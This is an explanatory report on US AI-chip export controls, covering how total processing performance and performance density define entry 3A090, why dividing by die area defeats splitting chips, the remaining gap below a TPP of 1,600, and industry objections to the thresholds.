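# Performance density in AI chip export controls: how dividing computing power by die area stops designs from being split into smaller chips

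## How the United States decides which AI chips need an export licence

United States export law defines performance density as a chip's computing power divided by the area of the silicon that does the computing. The rules use this ratio, together with a simpler measure of total computing power, to determine which artificial intelligence (AI) chips need a government licence before a company can ship them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the rules, announced the ratio in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November that year.

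The rules are aimed mainly at China. US officials worry that the Chinese military will use AI to plan operations faster and design better weapons, and that the Chinese state will use it for surveillance. A rule against "AI" would be hard to apply to hardware, because the same chip can train a translation model or a targeting model. Kendler (2022), who then ran export administration at BIS, said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls depend on a chip's technical parameters and are not tied to any definition of AI. Whether a chip needs a licence therefore depends on a few numbers, and a company that knows them can design chips that avoid the controls.

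### Dies, packages and memory

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A logic die mainly computes or routes data, while a memory die stores it. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package, the finished component that connects them to a circuit board. When several dies in one package work together as a single product, engineers call each one a chiplet.

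A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7 nm". Newer nodes have smaller numbers and generally fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. At about 16 nm and below, manufacturers use non-planar transistors (FinFET or gate-all-around), in which the channel that carries the current rises above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. The transistor's shape determines which silicon counts when calculating performance density.

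Most large AI chips also include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die in the same package and supply it with data. A "chip" bought by a data centre is therefore usually a package of several dies, only some of which compute. Nvidia's A100, the worked example here, has one large logic die and several stacks of HBM.

### What a control list entry does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts the export of the goods, software and technical knowledge on its Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, a technical description and one or more reasons for control, which determine the destinations that require a licence. An exporter finds the entry that describes the product and checks whether the destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter must apply for one unless an exception in the regulations covers the shipment.

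Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). That rule required a licence to export the chips to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so in effect most Chinese buyers could not buy them. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, so exporters cannot avoid the licence requirement by shipping a chip inside a server. The controls also cover many chips that factories outside the United States make with American software or equipment. Without that extension, they would not cover Nvidia's chips, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

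In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 43 more countries, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It also split the entry into paragraph .a, for the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b, for less powerful ones that a seller could ship to China after notifying BIS and waiting to see whether it objected. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-headquartered companies whose suppliers file certain reports.

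The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also revised the entry itself, for instance in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Anyone classifying a chip needs the text in force on the day of shipment, since a threshold quoted without a date may no longer apply.

### Total processing performance

BIS expresses a chip's computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. The October 2023 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), gives the formula:

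TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and running a neural network consists mostly of these computations. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chip makers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. As a result, 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the maker's datasheet, given as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) for whole numbers or as teraFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part.

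The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length puts different number formats on a common scale. A chip can often do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so without this correction, quoting the 8-bit figure would roughly double its score.

Two instructions in the rule's technical notes remove most of the exporter's remaining choice in the calculation. If the calculation gives different results for different number formats, the exporter must use the highest. The exporter must also use the chip's rate for dense matrices. Some chips can skip zeros in a matrix, and their makers often advertise this faster "sparse" rate, which can be twice the dense one.

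For the A100 the sum is short. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and the factor of 2 is already inside that figure:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100's 16-bit rate is half as high, at 312, and 312 × 16 also gives 4,992. Using the sparse 8-bit rate of 1,248 by mistake would give 9,984. The mistake is easy to make because 624 is both the dense 8-bit rate and the sparse 16-bit rate, and 624 × 16 gives the same wrong answer.

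The 2022 rule used a slightly different measure, "bits × TOPS". Commenters told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The rule's notes also set the bit length by the longest input or output. Read literally, that could make an 8-bit multiplication count as 32 bits if the chip added the results into a 32-bit running total, although the rule's own example treated 8-bit operations as 8 bits. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, so the size of the running total no longer affects the count. For ordinary chips the two measures give nearly the same number, and CSET treats the change as mostly a clarification.

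TPP is a theoretical peak, which the rule bases on the highest value the maker claims in its own literature. According to CSET, makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished product.

US export rules still use TPP after several rounds of rule-making. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, describes a new licence requirement for chips going to data centres that give companies with Chinese headquarters remote access to a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so this threshold is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s.

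### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia built for it

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if the chip met two thresholds. Its performance score had to be at least 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions across all its connections but excluding traffic to ordinary working memory.

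The idea behind the bandwidth limit was reasonable. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a fast chip with a slow connection spends part of its time waiting. A limit based on both processing speed and connection bandwidth would cover the chips best suited to large training runs and leave the rest of the market alone. Kendler presented it to exporters as a measure that applied only to the most advanced chips then in existence.

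Because 3A090 applied only to chips that exceeded both the performance limit and the bandwidth limit, a designer could avoid it by staying below either one, and would naturally choose the reduction that affected customers less. Nvidia reduced bandwidth. It made the A800 from the A100, and the H800 from the A100's faster successor, the H100, by lowering the chip-to-chip transfer rate below 600 gigabytes per second and leaving the performance that matters for AI unchanged. Nvidia could legally sell both in China without a licence under 3A090.

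The slower connections hurt Chinese buyers less on some jobs than on others, because some ways of dividing up a training run need far less traffic between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to think the slower connections were too weak a restriction. When it revised the rule a year later, it wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

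### What changed in October 2023

The revised 3A090 no longer has a bandwidth limit, so a TPP of 4,800 or more is enough by itself to put a chip in paragraph .a. For chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800, classification depends on performance density, with separate cutoffs for each paragraph.

(The rule's preamble is confusing on this point. In reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter in 3A090. The entry itself contains no such thing. A transfer-rate test survives only in 3A991.p, a much weaker entry for lesser chips, where the figure is 150 gigabytes per second.)

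Administration officials said a new "performance density threshold" would capture the A800 and the H800, Nvidia's two models for China, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily's report on the announcement, *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

Removing the bandwidth limit was enough to bring both the A800 and the H800 under the licence requirement, so BIS did not need performance density to catch them. The A800 kept the A100's TPP of 4,992, and the H800 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so both are above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's decision to slow the connections on these chips supports the same conclusion. It did so to avoid a rule that applied only at 4,800 and above, and it would have had no reason to if the chips had already been below 4,800.

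The officials' statement was not false, because both chips also exceed the highest density cutoff (the A800 only just), but it gives the wrong idea of what density is for. Another official's remark in the same report, that the rule draws a bright line against chips exceeding "either of the two parameters", is misleading in the same way, because 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP under 1,600, however dense it is.

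Performance density matters only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 1,600 and 4,800. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped the bandwidth limit without adding a density limit, a supplier could have exported three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, which together equal the TPP of one A100, without a licence. BIS said it added the density parameter to prevent buyers from getting around the controls by "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one.

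BIS could have simply lowered the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 for all chips. CSET's analysts think officials probably wanted to do something like this but saw that it would also cover gaming chips and old data-centre chips that nobody was worried about. BIS dealt with gaming chips mainly by exempting products with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. For the old data-centre chips, it needed a measure that would distinguish a small modern chip from a large outdated one with the same TPP. It used performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its applicable die area, meaning the total area in square millimetres of all its logic dies made on a process node with non-planar transistors. An outdated chip needs more silicon to do the same work, so its performance density is lower.

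## Why dividing by die area defeats splitting

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to prevent a simple workaround, replacing one large chip with several small ones. A limit on TPP alone doesn't prevent it. TPP is roughly proportional to the amount of silicon, so a designer can always make a chip small enough to pass.

Nvidia rates its H100 at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses 15,824 because it starts from the rounded 16-bit rate of 989.) If a TPP limit of 4,800 were the only rule, Nvidia could redesign the H100 as four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, which together would match the H100's computing power on paper, and sell them without a licence.

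A company that would have bought 10,000 H100s would have to buy and connect 40,000 quarter-size chips, which is inconvenient but the same kind of project. BIS acknowledged this in the 2023 rule when it wrote that even the weaker chips in paragraph .b could train large AI systems for "a sufficiently well-resourced actor".

Lowering the performance limit would not have prevented splitting, because a buyer could stay under any limit above zero by using more, smaller chips. To replace a chip of performance T with chips that each stay under a limit L, a buyer needs a little more than T/L of them. Replacing one H100 therefore takes four chips at a limit of 4,800 and ten at 1,600.

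A flat limit of 1,600 would also have caught the old data-centre chips that CSET mentions, such as Nvidia's V100, from 2017. The V100 can do 125 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000, and its die measures 815 mm². An eighth of a restricted chip, the H100, would have almost the same TPP, 1,979, on about 102 mm². A rule based on TPP alone would treat the two alike. Dividing TPP by die area separates them, giving about 2.5 for the V100 and 19.4 for the H100 slice.

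A limit on performance density would have covered modern gaming cards, which have as much computing power for their die area as data-centre chips do. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070 Ti has a TPP of 1,936, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, and buyers in China can get it only because BIS exempts gaming chips.

### The arithmetic of cutting a chip

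Take a chip with performance T and applicable die area A, and cut it into n equal parts. Each part has performance T/n and area A/n, so its performance density is

(T/n) ÷ (A/n) = T/A

Splitting a chip into n equal parts divides both its computing power and its die area by n, so each part has the same performance density as the original chip. Similarly, a coin cut from a gold bar weighs less than the bar but is just as dense.

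The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. If the die were split into equal parts, the 2023 thresholds would apply to each part as follows.

| Equal parts | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Performance density | Does 3A090 cover each part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, on TPP alone |
| 3 | 5,277 | 271 | 19.4 | Yes, on TPP alone |
| 4 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | Yes, because of density |
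| 9 | 1,759 | 90 | 19.4 | Yes, because of density |
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | No |

The quarter-size chips fall below the 4,800 TPP limit but are still controlled because of their density. Paragraph .a covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and the quarters' density is more than three times that minimum. Splitting the original chip into nine would not avoid the control either.

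*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large chips, treats a chip's computing power as roughly its transistor density multiplied by its area. Splitting a chip changes only the area, and dividing by area cancels that change. The resulting performance density depends mostly on the manufacturing process and on how much of the silicon the designer devotes to arithmetic.

Unequal parts don't help either. The density of the whole chip is the average of the densities of its parts, weighted by their areas:

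T/A = (A₁/A) × (T₁/A₁) + (A₂/A) × (T₂/A₂) + …

If one part of a split H100 has a performance density below 19.4, another part must have one above it. A designer could put the arithmetic circuits on one die and the caches on another and ship them separately, but the arithmetic die would then have a higher performance density than the H100.

In practice, each part would need extra circuits to work alone and to communicate with the others. These circuits add area without adding performance, so each part's performance density would be somewhat lower than the original chip's. If they added 20 per cent to the area, the density would fall from 19.4 to 16.2, still far above 5.92. For a quarter of an H100 to escape 3A090 altogether, its density would have to drop below 1.6, the lowest cutoff for a chip with that much performance. That would take about 2,470 mm² of logic silicon per quarter, up from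 204 mm², while the largest die that one standard lithography exposure can print (the reticle limit) is about 858 mm².

### The gap below a TPP of 1,600

The last row of the table shows a gap in the rule. A tenth of an H100 has a TPP of 1,583, and 3A090 sets no density limit for chips below 1,600. A company could therefore export ten of these chips without needing a licence under that entry, even though together they have the same TPP as an H100 and each has the same performance density.

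Older chips can get below the 1,600 TPP floor with fewer pieces. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, would need four pieces of 1,248 each, while a chip with a TPP of 21,000 would need 14. The floor has not risen with the performance of new chips (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) still gives 1,600), so matching the newest chip this way takes more pieces with each generation.

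Splitting a design into smaller chips does not lower its performance density, because the ratio does not depend on size. For the same reason, BIS could not use the ratio alone. A fingernail-sized piece of an H100 has the same density as the whole chip, and any small chip that a competent company makes with modern technology may match it. Without a minimum TPP, the density test would cover many minor data-centre parts that are no use for training large models.

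At least one design has fallen just below the TPP floor of 1,600. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, has a TPP of 1,936 on a 294 mm² die and a density of about 6.5, so paragraph .a covers it. The L2, which Tom's Hardware listed among Nvidia's rumoured products for China, uses the same AD104 silicon with its performance cut by about a fifth, to a TPP of 1,544. Its density of 5.2 would put it in paragraph .b if its TPP were 1,600, but at 1,544 it needs no licence under 3A090. Ten L2s have a combined TPP of 15,440, within 3 per cent of an H100's.

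### What ten small chips cost

Ten chips with the combined TPP of an H100 do not make an H100, and the difference is mostly in moving data.

Chip makers often split a product into chiplets, which saves money when done well. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that chiplets reduce costs overall, partly because a company can make each piece with the process that suits it. The pieces sit side by side on an interposer, a base layer whose fine wiring carries data faster and with less energy than a circuit board can. An exporter cannot use this method to get under the performance floor. CSET explains that the exporter must add up the performance of all the chips in a package and of all those on one circuit board. The exporter would therefore have to ship the ten parts of an H100 on ten separate boards, which cost more to join than chiplets on an interposer.

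According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, representing a piece of information inside a chip takes several orders of magnitude less energy than representing it in the wires outside, and data that moves between chips also takes up more chip space. The review lists this among the main reasons engineers try to fit more functions on one chip.

Links also add time, and the L2's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose ten L2s share one layer of a language model. The layer takes in 4,096 tokens (fragments of words), each represented by 8,192 numbers, and multiplies them by two matrices with 537 million weights in total, which takes about 4.4 trillion operations. An L2 can do 96.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so ten need about 4.6 milliseconds at their peak rate. One H100 needs about 4.4 milliseconds.

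At that point the H100 has finished the layer, but each L2 holds only a partial sum, and the ten must exchange and add these sums before the next layer can start. In a ring all-reduce, a common method for this, each chip sends about 121 megabytes, 1.8 times the size of the layer's output. Tom's Hardware lists no NVLink (Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection) for the L2, only a standard slot that carries 64 gigabytes per second, half in each direction. At that speed the exchange takes about 3.8 milliseconds, so the layer takes 8.3 milliseconds instead of 4.6. The same list gives 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink on Nvidia's larger H20, which would cut the exchange to less than 0.3 milliseconds.

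These are ideal figures, since chips rarely reach their peak rate and engineers can overlap part of the exchange with other computation. Engineers can also divide the work so that less data crosses the links. Far less crosses if each chip holds a few whole layers, and almost none if each runs its own copy of a model that fits in its memory (24 gigabytes on the L2). Ten small chips may therefore run a modest chatbot nearly as well as one H100 but train a large model much worse.

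Every separate chip also needs its own copies of circuits that a large chip has only once. Chips and Cheese's *Examining Centaur CHA's Die and Implementation Goals* describes this effect in Zeppelin, a processor die that AMD designed to work alone or joined to others. Each Zeppelin die uses area for links to its neighbours, and for USB and storage controllers that make most sense in a desktop computer. When AMD joins several of these dies, the processor has a copy of these circuits on every die. The added area is a larger share of a smaller piece. If linking and managing a piece took 10 mm², that would add 5 per cent to the area of a quarter of an H100 but 12 per cent to the area of a tenth.

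Splitting chips also adds packages, boards and power supplies. The Stanford review describes Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 large B200 chips. Each chip uses about a kilowatt, but the rack uses 120 kilowatts, so about 48 go to the rest of the system. Splitting each chip into ten would not multiply that overhead by ten, but it would increase it, because part of it comes with every board and there would be many more boards.

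Companies with unrestricted access to the best chips already face these difficulties at the largest scale. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power limits, network congestion and communication overhead are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centres. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need a million tenth-size chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that training very powerful models across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Its conclusion is much less certain for training spread over several data centres, and a buyer of L2s would use data centres rather than home computers.

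Using the gap below a TPP of 1,600 is therefore legal but expensive, at least for training. A Chinese buyer may also have less reason to use it than in 2023. A January 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows case-by-case review of an application to export a chip to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the applicant meets certain conditions. The H100 is below both limits, so applying for a licence to ship H100s may now be a better option than designing a chip with a tenth of its TPP.

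### No limit on the number of chips

Performance density is a property of each chip, and 3A090 does not limit how many chips a buyer can have. Data-centre chips with a TPP below 2,400 and a performance density below 3.2 need no licence under the entry, however many a buyer has.

The ratio makes computing power more expensive. The H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832. To match it with chips just under a performance density of 3.2, a buyer needs about 4,950 mm² of logic silicon (15,832 ÷ 3.2), six times as much as the H100 uses. The buyer also pays for the extra boards, links and electricity. A company or government with enough money can still get the same computing power this way.

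For some work, the performance penalty for complying may be small. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched possible chip designs that comply with the US limits and compared the best with a restricted chip at running large language models. The compliant designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill, when the model reads the user's prompt, and 27 per cent faster at decoding, when it produces its answer one token at a time. These results come from modelled designs and do not cover training. Still, if a chip that needs no licence can beat a restricted one at a common task, the lack of a limit on quantity matters more than one would conclude from the TPP figures.

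*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to the same weakness in the controls as a whole. They assume that someone can stop restricted buyers from combining lower-performance chips, but provide no way to stop them. The November 2026 rule on remote access counts computing power by the data centre, but as Morrison Foerster explain, it covers only chips and computers that the control list already classifies as advanced, so a data centre full of L2s would add nothing to the total.

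The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids this because its controls would apply to any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, rather than to individual chips. Splitting would not evade such a rule, even if each chip were below 1,600, because 170 chips a tenth the size of an H100 count as 17 H100s. But someone has to find out which chips are in a cluster, whereas an exporter can calculate a chip's density before shipping it.

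## The density thresholds and the chips they catch

An exporter compares a chip's TPP and performance density with four sets of cutoffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted these in October 2023 and kept them when it reissued all of entry 3A090 in February 2025.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
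| .b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| .b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The thresholds apply regardless of the type of chip. The entry lists graphics processors, neural processors, programmable chips and chips designed for a single application, among others.

A data-centre chip falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is below 1.6. The lower cutoff applies in the second range because the table's two .b rows overlap there. Paragraph .b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, but .a already covers any chip at 4,800 or more. An exporter sending a .b chip to China can give BIS 25 days' notice instead of applying for a full licence.

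Later rules have changed many of the provisions around these cutoffs but apparently not the cutoffs themselves. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews applications for China. That April, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved some dates in a note about when chip factories must presume that a chip falls under paragraph .a. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes destinations, remote access and the factories' presumption, but not the density cutoffs.

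### The cutoffs as minimum areas

A chip stays below a density cutoff only if its area is greater than its TPP divided by that cutoff. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs more than 625 mm² of logic silicon (2,000 ÷ 3.2) to fall outside 3A090, and more than 338 mm² (2,000 ÷ 5.92) to fall under 3A090.b instead of 3A090.a. The same division at the edges of each band gives the following areas in mm².

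| TPP | In .a if the area is | In .b if the area is | Outside 3A090 if the area is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 or less | 271 to 500 | More than 500 |
| Just under 2,400 | 405 or less | 406 to 749 | 750 or more |
| 2,400 | 405 or less | 406 to 1,500 | More than 1,500 |
| Just under 4,800 | 810 or less | 811 to 2,999 | 3,000 or more |

At a TPP of 2,400, the die area a chip needs to stay outside 3A090 doubles from 750 to 1,500 mm². A die at the reticle limit of about 858 mm² has a density of 2.8 at that TPP, well above the 1.6 threshold. Any single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more therefore comes under 3A090, however old its manufacturing process. A chip at or above 2,400 can stay outside the entry only if it combines several dies in one package. A single-die chip has to be large and stay below 2,400, and Nvidia has since designed such a chip.

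The 5.92 cutoff behaves differently because 4,800 ÷ 5.92 is about 811 mm², close to the largest practical die. Any larger die that reaches a density of 5.92 also reaches a TPP of 4,800, so the density test in .a.2 adds nothing. For smaller dies, the test lowers the TPP limit in proportion to die area. A die of 811 mm² may have a TPP of up to 4,800 before it enters .a, a die half that size may have 2,400, and a die a third of that size may have 1,600.

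### Where the three values come from

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it wanted a density parameter, but not how it chose the values 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6. CSET checked more than 100 chips against the new cutoffs but did not explain how the values were derived either.

The reasoning may exist but not be public. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to publish its policy justifications for the controls on electronics and computers. BIS replied that it tries to share such background, particularly in closed sessions, with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members. It also said it had worked extensively with them on revising the parameters of 3A090.

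We can guess at the reasons for these thresholds from the numbers. The most likely origin of 5.92 is the calculation just described, dividing the existing limit of 4,800 by the area of a die of nearly the maximum size. The 3.2 cutoff may be meant to exempt old data-centre chips such as Nvidia's V100, which has a density of about 2.5. The 1.6 cutoff is half of 3.2 and applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400. The V100 falls below that level, so BIS could set a stricter density limit there without restricting it.

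In the same rule, BIS asked the public how to refine the parameters so that they would cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

### Four older chips

Four Nvidia data-centre chips illustrate the cutoffs and cover all three possible results. The rates below are Nvidia's dense figures in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia's supplier made all four with non-planar transistors, so the whole logic die counts towards the area used in the calculation.

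| Chip | Rate × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | Outside 3A090 |
| A100 (2020) | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | .a |
| A30 (2021) | 330 × 8 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.20 | .b |
| L4 (2023) | 242 × 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.59 | .a |

The A100 is in .a because its TPP is above 4,800, regardless of its die area. Its density is also slightly above 5.92. If Nvidia had trimmed the TPP to just under 4,800 on the same die, the density would have been 5.8 and the chip would have been in .b.

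The V100 has a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, so its performance density must be below 3.2 to avoid the controls, and it is 2.45. Its die must be larger than 625 mm² to meet that limit, and it is 815 mm².

Nvidia built the A30 as a cheaper card on the A100's die, with a little over half the A100's performance. Its density is almost exactly 3.2. The 8-bit rate gives a TPP of 2,640, which divided by the die area of 826 mm² is 3.196. Nvidia also quotes a 4-bit rate of 661, which gives a TPP of 2,644 and a density of 3.201. If 3.2 were the only lower cutoff, the A30's status would depend on how Nvidia rounds its datasheet. But because the A30's TPP is above 2,400, the 1.6 cutoff also applies, and the chip would need more than 1,650 mm² of silicon, about twice what it has, to fall below it. The A30 is therefore in .b whichever rate the exporter uses.

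The L4 has the lowest TPP of the four chips, but it falls in the most restricted paragraph because its die is only 294 mm². With a TPP of 1,936, it would need a die larger than 327 mm² to fall in .b and larger than 605 mm² to fall outside the entry.

The V100's TPP is about 3 per cent higher than the L4's, yet a company can ship V100s to China without a licence under 3A090, but not L4s, because the L4 has a smaller die and therefore a higher performance density. According to CSET, denser chips usually use less energy too, and the L4 does. A buyer needs about eight of either chip to match the TPP of one H100, but eight V100s draw up to 2,400 watts and eight L4s about 580, against 700 for the H100 itself. The density test therefore restricts the chip that is the better substitute for the H100, at least on electricity.

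The L4 is still in 3A090.a, but since January 2026 an exporter who meets certain conditions no longer faces a presumption of denial. The chip qualifies for case-by-case review because its TPP and memory bandwidth are far below the limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### The exemption for chips not meant for data centres

A note to 3A090 exempts gaming chips and any others with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers did not design or market for data centres.

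According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the note is meant to ensure that in future the new parameters "do not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). Without an exemption, a fixed density limit would cover more ordinary consumer products with each generation. Suppose a mid-range gaming chip has a 300 mm² die and a density of 3. Its TPP is 900, below the floor of 1,600. If better manufacturing doubles the density, a later chip of the same size has a TPP of 1,800 and a density of 6, which would put it in .a even though it would still be a mid-range gaming chip.

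The exemption depends on the meaning of "designed or marketed", which the entry does not define. CSET expects BIS and companies' lawyers to check whether the chip has features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and whether the designer's press releases or datasheets promote it for data centres. Nvidia uses the same AD104 die in the L4 and in the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, and both have densities above 5.92. The L4 is in .a and the gaming card is exempt because of what Nvidia built around the die and how it markets each card.

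Under another note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text, exporters do not count exempt chips when classifying a computer that contains them. A gaming laptop therefore falls outside entry 4A090, and a server filled with gaming cards appears to as well.

The exemption ends above a TPP of 4,800, though the controls are still lighter than for data-centre chips. CSET gives the example of the GeForce RTX 4090, a top-end gaming card that exceeds the limit but that a seller could send to China under the notice procedure. The exemption only postpones the problem it was written to solve, because the limit is fixed and more gaming chips will pass it as they improve.

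BIS asked for help to define chips that are not meant for data centres. In reply, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), a trade group whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, proposed defining a data centre as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data. The definition was meant to separate places where several customers train AI models from the many devices that only run them. The association also asked BIS to exempt any chip that shops sell from stock, without restriction, for buyers to install themselves, because it thinks nobody can effectively control goods sold that way.

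The association has a point about enforcement, since a government can hardly vet every customer of an electronics shop. But you can't tell much about what a chip can do from how a company sells it. A retail exemption without a TPP limit would completely free the RTX 4090 and every faster gaming card after it. BIS had not adopted the idea by February 2025, when the exemption still had the two conditions set in 2023.

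### The industry's objection to density

The Semiconductor Industry Association also challenged the 5.92 cutoff. A data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 can use the notice procedure if its density is below 5.92 but needs a full licence if its density is higher. The association asked BIS to open the notice procedure to all chips with a TPP below 4,800, and wrote that it could see no "national-security-based or other logical reason" to exclude some of them because of their density.

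The association's argument starts from the gaming exemption. BIS does not control chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not meant for data centres, and the association takes this as an official judgement that such chips are less powerful. If TPP measures power, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 is equally powerful whatever its die size. Oddly, the RTX 4090 qualifies for the notice procedure while the L4, with less than half its TPP, does not, which supports the complaint. The association's members also have money at stake, since China accounted for 35 per cent of US chip sales in 2022.

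But BIS exempted gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 because they are awkward to use in data centres, and that reason does not apply to chips built for data centres. The association's proposal would also make splitting worthwhile again. A company could split an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sell them to China by giving notice. It would not need to give notice for many other countries on the control list. CSET reads the 2023 rule as allowing a chip eligible for the notice procedure to go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence or notification.

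BIS could still have objected to large orders for China, because exporters state the quantity on the notice form. This safeguard is weak because, as the association complained, customers usually order a few samples first, so the exporter does not know the final quantity when it files. Under the 2023 rule, a seller planning several shipments on one purchase order also only had to notify BIS before the first one.

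The splitting argument answers only part of what the association said. Two chips with a TPP of 3,000 are equally powerful whatever their density, and a buyer needs six of either to pass one H100. Density affects the cost of those six. Matching an H100's TPP with chips just under the 5.92 threshold takes about 2,670 mm² of logic silicon in total, more than three times the 814 mm² needed with chips as dense as the H100. The extra silicon means fewer chips from each wafer and, usually, more electricity. This justifies stricter treatment of dense chips below a TPP of 4,800, but it does not explain why the line should be at 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 needs a full licence for China if its die measures 500 mm² but only a notification if it measures 510 mm², a difference that would hardly matter to anyone building a cluster.

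## What counts as die area in chiplets, packages and boards

For a product with a single logic die, such as the H100, the density calculation uses the area of that die. Many newer AI products contain several dies made with different manufacturing processes, sometimes stacked on top of each other. For these products, the exporter has to decide which pieces of silicon to count.

A data-centre product with a TPP of 3,500 and one 500 mm² compute die has a performance density of 7.0, so it falls under 3A090.a and needs a full licence for China. If another 100 mm² of silicon in the package also counts, the density drops to 5.8 and the product moves to 3A090.b, where the exporter can use the notice procedure. Under corrections that BIS (2024) made to the October 2023 rule, the notice must state the chip's performance density as well as its TPP, so exporters have to commit to a figure.

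Counting more processing units raises a product's TPP and makes a licence requirement more likely, while counting more area lowers its performance density and makes one less likely. An exporter trying to avoid a licence would therefore want to include as much silicon as possible in the die area.

### The wording of the definition

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined applicable die area to cover "all die area of logic dies" made with "a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture".

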